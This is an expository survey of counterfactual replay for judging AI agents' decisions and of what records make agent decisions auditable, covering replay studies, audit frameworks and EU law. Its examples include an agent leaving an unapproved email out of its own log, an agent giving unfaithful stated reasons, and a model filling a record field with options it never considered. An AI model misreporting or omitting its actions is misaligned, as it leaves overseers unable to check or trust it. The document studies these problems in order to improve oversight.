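Counterfactual replay estimates how much one decision changed an agent's chance of success. A researcher returns the agent to the moment before the decision, makes it take a different action and lets it finish. A replay can show that more work would have fixed a failed patch, but whether the agent was wrong to stop also depends on what it could have known and what resources the extra work would have used.

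### The procedure

A replay has six steps:

1. Save the state before the decision, including files, running programs and everything the agent has read so far.
2. Restore that state in a separate copy.
3. Execute another action in place of the original one.
4. Let the same agent continue until it finishes or reaches its limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, because the agent's later choices vary from run to run.
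6. Do the same with the original action, and compare the average outcomes.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, define the worth of a decision as a difference between two averages:

Δ = E[Y | h, do(a), μ] − E[Y | h, do(a′), μ]

Here Y is the outcome, h the history up to the decision, a the chosen action, a′ the alternative, and μ the agent that continues afterwards. do(a) means that someone executes the action rather than looks for past runs in which the agent chose it. If there are several alternatives, the second term averages over them.

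The value of a decision depends on the alternatives and on which model continues from it. Submitting a patch may be worse than running one more test but better than deleting the file. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 200 points where a small model had made an error on a competition maths problem and had a larger model continue from each one. They labelled 65 of these points recoverable because the larger model succeeded at least half the time. The small model might not have recovered from those errors, since it solved only 20% of these problems before training, compared with 50% for the larger one.

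### Replaying a decision to stop

Suppose the login agent submits its patch and the patch fails. A researcher restores the state just before the submission, replaces the submission with another round of testing, and lets the agent finish 20 times without telling it that the patch was broken. Nine runs produce a working patch, a success rate of 0.45. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20), or about 0.11, so the true rate probably lies between 0.23 and 0.67. Submitting the same patch again would fail every time, so the estimated effect of submitting instead of testing again is 0 − 0.45 = −0.45.

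Continuing would have helped here, but the agent didn't know that this patch was broken. Let p be the share of working patches among those that would have looked equally good to the agent. Suppose that more work repairs 45% of the broken ones, never damages a working one, and reduces the payoff by 0.05 of the task's value. By the stopping rule derived earlier, the agent should continue only if p is below 1 − 0.05/0.45, or about 0.89.

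If p is 0.60, the agent should have continued. If p is 0.95, submitting was the right decision even though this particular patch failed.

The 20 replays give the figure of 0.45, but estimating p requires the outcomes of many similar submissions. Replaying only failures also doesn't show how often more work breaks a good patch. If p is 0.85 and the damage rate is 3%, the average gain from continuing drops from 0.068 to 0.15 × 0.45 − 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.042. This is below the cost of continuing, so the agent should submit after all.

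A good outcome can hide a bad decision in the same way. If the agent carelessly skips a quick test and the patch happens to work, replaying the run with the test will show no improvement.

### Repairing failed runs with one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test whether a model can find and repair the mistake in another agent's failed run. The agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as calculating the compensation owed for late deliveries. A program compared the final state with the correct one, checking each refund to the cent. The 62 failed runs averaged 66 steps and came from small models that had failed the same task in at least two of three attempts.

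The diagnosing model was given the whole run, told that it had failed, and chose one step and one replacement action. To restore the state before that step, the replay software re-executed every earlier action and checked that each tool result matched the original byte for byte. It then executed the replacement and had the original agent continue from there five separate times. The software also removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that the diagnosing model couldn't pass instructions to the agent.

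As a control, the agent also continued five times after its own original action at the same step. Canale and Soulis call this a placebo and subtract its success rate from the success rate after the replacement. Without this control, they would have credited the diagnosing models with recoveries that would have happened anyway. When they picked a step at random and changed nothing, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations.

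The 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by between 32 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 51 points (Grok 4.7, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63). None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's gain rose to 47 points when the researchers raised its setting. There were five failures that no model repaired.

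In one run, the agent sent the customer either an incomplete email about late-delivery compensation or no email at all. The diagnosing models proposed four kinds of repair.

| Replacement action | Models that chose it | Successes after replacement | Successes after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 5 of 5 (seven models) or 4 of 5 (two models) | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
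| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The run had no single decisive mistake, since either a new email or an earlier lookup could repair it. A repair can also work without revealing the original cause. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy and correcting the payment may work equally well as repairs.

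Five continuations are too few to measure the value of one decision precisely. If the true success rates are near one half, the difference in observed success rate between two groups of five has a standard error of 0.32. Reducing this to 0.05 would take 200 continuations in each group. The average over 62 runs is much more reliable than any single row of the table.

The study also tested stopping directly. The last action in every run was the agent's declaration that the task was complete, and the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol replace it in all 62 runs. 28% of the continuations succeeded. The placebo rate was zero, because declaring an unchanged task complete again must fail. When Sol could choose which step to replace, it gained 45 points over the placebo. At least 19 of the failures involved a refund the customer shouldn't have received, and none of the agent's tools could reverse a refund.

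Across all models, the models voluntarily chose the last step in 117 diagnoses, and 90% of the resulting continuations succeeded. In those runs, the models had recognised that one action was missing at the end, so the 90% success rate doesn't apply to stopping in general.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures during a run. Before each irreversible action, the supervising model saw the run so far, and it could replace one such action per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail. They mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs to count unnecessary interventions.

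Four models took both roles. The table shows how many percentage points they added to the success rate on the same 62 failing runs.

| Model | Diagnosis after the failure | Live supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 36 |

Only Sol's difference was statistically significant. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, Sol made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Sol also tended to intervene earlier. Canale and Soulis suggest that an early lookup leaves the later decision to the agent, which may repeat its mistake. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model that the researchers didn't test on diagnosis, gained 44 points as a supervisor and was statistically indistinguishable from Gemini.

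The supervisors intervened in one to eight of the 25 successful runs and did almost no harm there. False alarms may be this harmless only in this environment, because most of these interventions were refunds or emails after which the agent could still finish its task.

The live results are better evidence of the quality of the original decisions than the diagnoses are, because the live supervisors did not know the outcome. When they prevented a failure, the record often already contained the information needed to choose a better action. But the supervisors could reason at length before answering, while the agents ran with reasoning switched off, so a decision that a supervisor could improve may have been the best the agent could make.

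These results come from one simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also worked as one of the shop's agents. The diagnoses also varied when repeated. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same runs again, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, and the measured effect on each run changed by 21 points on average.

### Choosing the alternative without seeing the original action

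Meng and colleagues use replay to train agents rather than to review them. Their method, PCCC-RL (for prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit), rewards an action according to how much better it did than an alternative. The alternative must be based only on the history before the decision, not on the action the agent took or how the run ended.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions, one that always succeeds (reward 1) and one that always fails (reward 0). If the comparison always uses the action the agent just took, the difference is zero and the agent learns nothing. If a coin flip picks the alternative instead, the good action scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average and the bad one scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so training favours the good action.

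*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with a different rule, which requires the alternative to differ from the action taken. This can change the size of the result considerably. Suppose an agent takes one action 90% of the time, and that action leads to success with probability 0.50, while its other actions do so with probability 0.40. Compared with a random draw from all its actions at their usual frequencies, the usual action raises the probability of success by 0.50 − (0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 0.01. Compared only with the other actions, it raises it by 0.10.

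Both figures are correct, but the first compares the action with the agent's ordinary behaviour and the second with doing something else. For training, Meng and colleagues prove that an alternative drawn from the history alone leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, while one that depends on the action taken can distort that direction.

A reviewer who already knows what went wrong can usually find an action that would have prevented the failure, and almost any decision looks bad next to that action. The diagnosing models in ReplayRCA chose their replacements with the same hindsight. This is useful for finding repairs, but their scores don't measure how unreasonable the original actions were.

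### Correcting predictions with a random subset of replays

Replaying every decision during training would be very expensive. PCCC-RL therefore uses a small model to predict the worth of each decision and replays only a random subset. The corrected estimate is

Δ̂ = d + (S/q) × (D − d)

where d is the predicted worth, q the probability of choosing this decision for replay, and D the difference in outcome between the two replayed branches. S is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 otherwise.

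Suppose the true worth is 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 and q is 0.25. Three times out of four, the method does not replay the decision, and the estimate stays at 0.2. In the remaining quarter of cases, D averages 0.4, so the estimate averages 0.2 + 4 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1.0. The overall average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4, which equals the true worth. Dividing by q makes each replay also count for the similar decisions that the method did not replay.

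This works only if the method records the probabilities it actually used and fixes each prediction before the replay's result is known. A single estimate can still be far off. In the example, a replay in which the original action succeeds and the alternative fails gives D = 1 and an estimate of 3.4, although the true worth cannot exceed 1.

Meng and colleagues checked the accuracy in an artificial environment with 2,000 decision points, where they could calculate each decision's exact value by going through every possible future. The root-mean-square error was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 after correction. Choosing decisions for replay with equal probability gave a slightly lower error, 0.065, than PCCC-RL's own rule, which favours decisions with a large expected influence on training.

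These errors are for the average of 256 estimates per decision. Averaging that many independent estimates divides their random error by 16. If nearly all of the remaining error is random, as the theory implies, a single estimate would typically be off by about 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. That can be accurate enough for training, which combines thousands of decisions, but it is far too inaccurate for judging one of them.

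The researchers then trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several linked facts. An answer counted only if it was correct and the agent had named all the supporting passages. PCCC-RL reached 56.7% on HotpotQA and 36.8% on MuSiQue, a similar benchmark. These scores are 4.2 and 3.9 points higher than those of a method that had the same access to replays but lacked the random-sampling correction.

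The improvement built up over many training updates. After a single update from the same starting point and the same replay records, the advantage was 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither was distinguishable from zero. C3, another replay-based training method, came within 0.9 points of PCCC-RL on both benchmarks and outperformed it on MuSiQue at the highest computing budget compared.

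### Documents that look useless but change the search

Replay can also remove a piece of information instead of changing an action. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) used it in *Bridge Evidence* to test whether documents that look useful to a reader are the ones a search agent needs. Their agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions with up to four searches each. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run.

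One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming. The agent first found a passage that named Linda Lingle as governor but didn't mention her party. A reader with only this passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent used her name in its next search and found her party.

The researchers measured apparent usefulness by giving a model the question and one document, and checking whether its answer improved. They measured causal usefulness by deleting the document and combining the effects on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. Over 23,322 observations, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.026, so apparent usefulness was almost no help in predicting causal usefulness. In 35.7% of cases, a document looked useless but deleting it made the run worse.

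The finding that 35.7% of documents looked useless but still mattered adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of documents helped the reader at all, and 36.9% had a positive causal score, so if the two measures were unrelated, about 35.6% (0.967 × 0.369) would still fall into this group. The paper notes this, and also reports almost no correlation with causal usefulness when the reader is replaced with the scores search engines use to rank documents.

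A more serious problem is the lack of a placebo. Deleting any document changes the text the model sees, which may redirect the search even if the document was irrelevant. On average, deleting a document made the final answer very slightly better, and the median effect was zero. Some of the apparent causal usefulness may therefore be noise, which would also push the correlation towards zero. Replays that delete a document known to be irrelevant would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the agent.

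The Hawaii example still shows how the two can differ, and further evidence supports its mechanism. Names and topics typical of the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. A reviewer who checks only whether a document contained the answer would miss this use of it.

### What can't be restored

Replay requires a state that can be restored and used again without affecting anyone. A code repository in an isolated container can be restored this way, but an email that has reached its recipient can't be undone, and rerunning the step would send a second one. Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions require isolation or a reliable simulation. The decisions with the most serious consequences are therefore often the hardest to replay.

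Even a careful copy of the state may omit something. Meng and colleagues restored states 39,936 times and found no mismatch, but they could check only the next tool result and the parts of the state they had listed. Li and colleagues ran their training tasks three times beforehand and kept only those that behaved consistently, so their results don't apply to the tasks they removed.

Other people's reactions are even harder to reproduce. Suppose the alternative to submitting the login patch was to ask the developer what should happen to accounts without an email address. Continuing the replay requires an answer, but the real developer may now know that the patch failed, and might answer differently than they would have at the time. A language model could play the developer, but the result would depend partly on how well it imitates that person.

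### Randomness, cost and new model versions

A single replay is weak evidence. If the agent had a 45% chance of success after continuing, one replay would fail more often than not and might suggest that stopping made no difference. Repeating the replay reduces this uncertainty but takes more agent time. An attempt at one of the software repairs described earlier can take 15 minutes, so 20 continuations could take up to five hours for one decision.

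In Li and colleagues' training, replays took 133 of 321 GPU-hours. With the same total GPU time, the method still solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 36.7% for ordinary training. In a smaller test with a single training run, the advantage shrank when replay took twice as much GPU time and disappeared when it took four times as much. The researchers replayed at most four decisions per agent run and never a decision to submit, so their results don't show whether the agents stopped at the right time.

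Replaying an old decision with a new version of the model measures the decision's worth when the new version continues from it, and the new version may continue differently from the original. Meng and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error. If the two versions would choose differently at most 1% of the time at each step, and 20 steps remain, their chances of success can differ by at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. The decision's worth is the difference between two such chances, so it can change by up to twice as much. This is the worst case, but it is large enough to turn a helpful decision into a harmful one. Replaying a decision later therefore requires the original model, which a commercial provider can change or withdraw.

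### Decisions that depend on each other

Replaying one decision at a time can mislead when the outcome depends on several decisions together. Suppose the login patch contains a fault that either of two tests would expose, and the agent skipped both. Adding either test makes the run succeed, so each omission appears responsible for the entire loss. Adding the two estimates together would count the same loss twice.

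The opposite happens if the patch contains two separate faults. Correcting either one alone leaves the login page broken, so neither decision appears to matter, although correcting both would fix the page. This probably explains some of the failures in ReplayRCA that no single action could repair. The 13 runs with three or more kinds of error in the final state gained only 13 points on average, compared with 74 points for runs in which the agent had only left out a refund and an email, or left the email incomplete. A researcher can replay combinations of decisions, but even ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 combinations.

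### How replay differs from a calibration curve

The 20 replays of the login agent's decision show what would have happened if it had continued, but not whether the agent is usually overconfident. A calibration curve can show that because it covers many decisions.

Replays can also test a single confidence estimate, which a calibration curve cannot do. If the login agent had continued and estimated its chance of success at 0.80, nine successes in 20 replays from that point would be good evidence that the estimate was too high. The original outcome alone would be weak evidence, because a run with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five.

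Neither method shows why the agent stopped. It may have considered the patch correct, overlooked a failing test, or learned in training to finish quickly. Three agents that stopped for these different reasons would have the same success rate in replay if they continued in the same way from the restored state.

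## What must be recorded for a decision to be reviewed

A decision is reviewable if a third party can later check it against the evidence, rules and authority that applied when the agent made it. Counterfactual replay needs the original model and a restorable state, and often one of these is no longer available. A reviewer can still judge the decision without replay if the agent and the software around it kept an adequate record.

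Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund $80 for headphones that arrived 41 days earlier. She writes that the left side has stopped working and attaches a video. The shop accepts returns for any reason for 30 days and refunds faulty goods for up to a year. An LLM agent closes the request without refunding her.

The agent made a mistake by not looking into the fault. People can discover this only if the shop kept the necessary records. A refusal can be unreviewable even if it is explained, logged, reproducible or correct, and a reviewable refusal can still be wrong.

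| Property | A case with this property but not the others |
|---|---|
| Explained | The customer receives a clear paragraph about the 30-day limit, but the shop keeps no copy of her message or the policy to check it against. |
| Logged | An entry shows that the agent used the "close request" tool at 10:02. It contains neither the evidence nor the rule. |
| Reproducible | Engineers can rerun the agent on the same input, and it refuses every time. They still don't know which rule it applied. |
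| Correct | Another customer simply changed his mind after 41 days. The agent rightly refuses, but the shop has nothing to show why. |
| Reviewable | The record shows that the agent applied the 30-day rule to a complaint about a fault. The decision is wrong, and nobody can rerun it because the provider has withdrawn the model. |

The last case overlaps with the second, since every reviewable decision needs some kind of log. The log doesn't need to explain the model's internal computation.

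### Reviewing the process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. With a few exceptions, such as discrimination, the courts consider whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They may take advice but can't hand the whole decision to someone else, and they have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues apply this approach to automated decisions in any sector, but they don't propose holding companies to the legal standards for public bodies.

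A reviewer who works this way doesn't have to understand how a model produces its output. The reviewer can check whether the refund agent considered everything relevant by comparing what the customer sent with what the agent opened. Cobbe and colleagues also argue that many faults arise outside the model, for example in the purpose an organisation uses it for. If someone at the shop left the rule on faulty goods out of the agent's instructions, even a perfect explanation of the model's computation would not reveal the cause.

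They therefore want records from four stages of the process:

- commissioning, such as why the shop automated refusals and who assessed the risks
- model building, including how developers chose, trained and tested the model
- decision-making, meaning the inputs, outcome and consequences of each request
- investigation, such as later audits and what the shop disclosed about them

The recorded information should be accurate, complete and proportionate in its detail, and it should be relevant and comprehensible to the people who will ask for an account. An engineer who has to repair the agent needs different information from a court that has to assign liability. The framework does not specify what the record of a single decision should contain.

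### Two records of one refund

The shop's agent might leave only the note "Reviewed, not eligible, 92% confident." The table shows a fuller record of the same decision and what a reviewer could not find out without each field.

| Field | Entry | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and outcome | Refund of $80 for headphones; closed without payment on 6 March at 10:02 | What did the agent decide, and when? |
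| Evidence seen | Order record and customer's message; the video failed to open | Did the agent consider everything relevant? |
| Rule applied | Refund policy, version 7, rule 2: returns within 30 days | Was this the right rule, in the version then in force? |
| Authority | The agent may close requests of up to $100 without staff | Was the agent allowed to decide alone? |
| Options rejected | Asking for the video again; passing the request to staff | Did the agent consider a more careful course? |
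| Confidence | 0.92 that the refusal follows the policy; the agent may act alone from 0.90 | What was the agent confident about, and was that enough to act? |
| Reason for stopping | The delivery date settles the matter under rule 2 | Did the agent finish the review or give up? |
| Limits | The refusal does not establish that the headphones work | What may other people conclude from the refusal? |
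| Challenge | The customer can write to the support team within 14 days | Where can she object, and until when? |

A reviewer with the fuller record can find the mistake quickly. The customer reported a fault, but the agent applied the rule for returns without a fault and never saw her video. It should have asked her to send the video again. The short note doesn't show what the 92% refers to, which might be the delivery date, the reading of the policy or the chance that a supervisor would agree.

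If a confidence figure is recorded, the threshold applied to it must also be recorded, because the same figure can lead to different actions under different thresholds. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a company's text classifier that returns yes, no or "to be decided". Each record contains the probabilities, the threshold, the final answer and the versions of the model and policy.

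In the refund case, 0.92 is above the shop's threshold of 0.90, so the agent was allowed to act alone. But suppose a staff review costs $4 and a wrong refusal costs the shop $60 in complaints and lost business. The escalation rule given earlier would set the threshold at 1 − 4/60, or about 0.93, so the agent should have passed the request to staff. The reviewer can trace this part of the fault to whoever set the threshold.

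The software around the agent can fill in many of these fields, including the files opened, the policy version and the spending limit. Only the model can supply the options it rejected and its reason for stopping, and its account may not match what influenced it.

### When a record is sufficient

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a test for deciding which fields a record needs. A record is sufficient if it is true and gives an outsider, who can consult nothing else except the documents it refers to, enough information to do four things:

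- explain why the decision came out as it did
- determine how far other people may rely on it
- derive it again, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it

Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses and tests each question by removing it. A question passes if at least one of the uses fails when a record covers only the other nine. For example, without the entry on limits, a warehouse worker might take the refusal as proof that the headphones work and put them back on sale.

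The refund record above covers seven of the ten questions. It should also state that the request needed a decision because two rules could apply, that the refusal depends on the recorded delivery date being right, and whether someone else could repeat the decision. Another person could recalculate the 41 days but might judge differently whether to ask for the video again.

Brandes separates four properties of a record that are easy to confuse:

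- *Conformance* means that the record has the right form, which a program can check.
- *Adequacy* means that its answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge.
- *Fidelity* means that it is true, which nobody can establish from the record alone.
- *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision may be wrong.

Conformance to a record format guarantees little. Brandes took an earlier format of his own and emptied every field of a record as far as the format allowed. The record still conformed, although it contained no claim, no rule and no way to object. Stricter checks rejected it but accepted a falsified record of a vote on how to label an item, in which one annotator's dissent had been changed to agreement. Because Brandes wrote the format, the checks and the test records, these results show what such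 checks can miss, but not how often they miss it in practice.

Brandes also examined 25 real records from 25 online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state their reasons when they restrict a user's content, and most of these statements go into a public database. The form has a field for why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the 25 statements had no free text explaining this. None included instructions for challenging the decision. The law requires that information in the statement sent to the user, but the database has no field for it. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. Under a stricter reading of the grading rule, 24 statements lacked the explanation.

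### Following the whole run

An agent may take dozens of steps before it closes a request, so a reviewer may also need to know how it got there. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under review, c the context in which it happened, ν the verdict (comply or violate), r the component or chain of people and components responsible, and σ the protection of the record against changes. Each part needs its own kind of evidence.

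| Dimension | What an auditor must establish | How it could fail for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened | The log shows a database query but not which order the agent looked up |
| Coverage of the lifecycle | In what context it happened | The log omits that the agent first tried to pay and a spending check blocked it |
| Checkable policy | Whether the action complied | No field shows whether staff approved the refusal |
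| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was responsible | The log names the agent that closed the request but not the one that assigned it |
| Intact evidence | Whether the record is trustworthy | Anyone with database access can edit old entries |

Nian and colleagues also define measures for each dimension. If the agent took ten actions that the shop's rules cover and the log contains nine of them, the action coverage rate is 0.9. If each entry should have five fields and only three are kept on average, the record fidelity is 0.6. A log can have high action coverage and still contain too little detail to reconstruct what happened.

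A rule is undecidable if every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on. Suppose the shop requires staff approval for refusals above $100, but its log format has no field for approvals. An auditor then can't tell whether the agent complied, however many entries the log contains. If two of the shop's five rules involve approvals, an auditor can decide only the other three, so the decidability rate is 0.6.

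Nian and colleagues give only indirect evidence that current agents keep inadequate records. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, but a security weakness doesn't show that a log is incomplete. They have more direct evidence that better records are practical. Aegis, a tool that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed log entry, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, or roughly a third of a second over 40 calls.

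Aegis recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. The researchers' own group developed the tools that produced this evidence, and nobody has yet used the framework for a complete audit of a deployed system. The framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as requiring approval above $100, and not matters of judgment, such as whether the customer described a genuine fault.

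### Decisions not to act

Most agent logs list only tool calls, so they leave out decisions that produce no call. An ordinary log would not show that the refund agent decided not to ask for the video again. It also would not show that an agent considered escalation and rejected it, or meant to make a request but never did.

Such gaps can make statistics based on the log misleading. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests, and the agent pays 600, refuses 250 and leaves 150 untouched. Refusals make up 29% of the 850 decisions in the log, but 40% of customers received no money. To notice the difference, a reviewer must compare the log with a list of incoming requests from another source, such as the mail server.

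Even a log with fields for approvals and retries may be ambiguous. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't by itself distinguish a phase that never took place from one that wasn't recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase. If the software records "escalation considered" and then "not escalated", reviewers can treat the absence of a handover as evidence about a decision. Chandrasekaran's classifier avoids part of the problem by treating "to be decided" as an answer, so every deferral leaves an entry.

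Because nobody can record everything an agent didn't do, the shop could require the agent to record its choice at set points, such as before it refuses money, when its confidence is close to the threshold, and whenever it stops before reading all the evidence.

### Why an unaltered log can be incomplete

Organisations also make claims about many decisions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

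Tamper-evident logs, which suppliers often offer as proof of what an agent did, cannot reveal an event that the agent never recorded. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, so a later change can be detected if an outside party holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. A digital signature on the log shows who supplied the entries.

Zhao's proof compares two histories. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the second, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log and its signatures are identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both. But the claim that every email sent had approval is true only in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

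This leads to three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent's actions:

- *Coverage.* Evidence that the agent doesn't control must rule out unrecorded violations. One source is a mail gateway that every message has to pass.
- *Authorization.* An independent record must show that a person approved the action with its important details, such as the recipient and the attached file. A click that the agent's own chat window recorded is not enough.
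- *Completeness.* The auditor must test completeness separately, because an intact log may still lack entries.

Suppose a firm's agent log is signed and passes every check but lists three emails with attachments, while the email gateway recorded four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the auditor can't yet call it a violation. It is easier to contradict the claim that all the agent's emails were approved than to support it. One unapproved email from the agent is enough to contradict it, provided the record of approvals is complete, but supporting it requires evidence about every email in the period.

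Zhao proved these results for a simplified model but did not test the method on a real agent. A preprint by Dai and colleagues that Zhao cites gives some experimental support. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over this log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

A record can also be intact and accurate but cover only part of what it appears to. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which the program stopped reading 74 of them at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprint of each of these readings was valid, but only for the part the program read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished, which population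 it came from, and what it excluded and why. In the refund record, "the video failed to open" serves this purpose.

### What European law requires

EU law imposes some of these duties, but only for certain systems and decisions. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system.

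| Provision | Applies to | Requires | Does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | A log from an independent source, or the reasons and rejected options for each decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People can oversee the system, understand its limits and override or stop it | In general, a person's approval of each decision |
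| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III and significantly affect a person | On request, the deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Access to the full log or the model |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A legal basis in contract, law or explicit consent, and safeguards such as human intervention | Human involvement in minor decisions, or any particular form of log |

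Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations doesn't show whether they stayed aware of it. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where Article 12 requires the log to include particular details and Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match.

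High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists the first, which covers uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises. The second is AI in products covered by the EU safety laws that Annex I lists. An agent that screens job applicants would normally fall under Annex III, but a shop's refund agent would normally belong to neither group.

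*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 12 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

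The amendment did not change or postpone Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation. But that right applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are postponed. It is therefore doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but as Cobbe and colleagues stress, it covers only solely automated decisions. It does not cover a bank whose staff genuinely decide on each loan after reading an agent's recommendation. Refusing a customer $80 for headphones is probably not significant enough to be covered, although she might argue that denying her money the shop owes her has a legal effect.

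In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice clarified what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. Under this article, the Court held, the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the assessment and how. Giving her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be.

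The ruling does not require a company to publish its algorithm. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### The costs of fuller records

The refund record contains the customer's message and possibly a video filmed in her home. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with keeping everything a future reviewer might want. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. The shop could store a fingerprint of the video instead of a copy, which would later prove whether a given file was the one the customer sent. But if everyone had deleted the video, no reviewer could find out what it showed.

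Large logs are hard to review as well as to store. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day in 40 steps each produces 40,000 log entries a day, which would take a reviewer about 11 hours to read at one second per entry. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide what matters, whether or not the organisation intends it to. A short record of each decision, with a link to the detailed log, is easier to use than the log alone.

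People may also write records to look good. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most respondents who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

Compulsory fields can also encourage uninformative entries. One platform in Brandes's sample filled the required field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". The example records supplied with Brandes's format used identical text about how to object in five unrelated domains, from label disputes to software approval. A language model can produce such text even more easily, and could fill in an "options rejected" field without having considered any options.

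Searching many records for repeated wording would reveal some of these formulas. To catch a false entry, the shop needs a second source, such as a file server log showing whether the agent ever requested the video.

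## Whether an agent's stated reasons can be verified

The shop can compare a log entry about a video with the file server's own log, but no second source records why a model refused a refund. This gap gives rise to an argument that nobody can audit such decisions at all:

1. To audit a decision is to check whether the information available at the time justified it.
2. This requires the reasons that produced the decision.
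3. Nobody can confirm that an agent's stated reasons are the ones that produced it.
4. Therefore nobody can audit the agent's decision.

A stated reason is faithful if it influenced the decision, whether or not it is true. The headphones did arrive 41 days earlier, but that reason isn't faithful if the agent refused because the customer's message was rude. The conclusion follows if the three premises hold, but each has important exceptions.

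### Auditing many decisions at once

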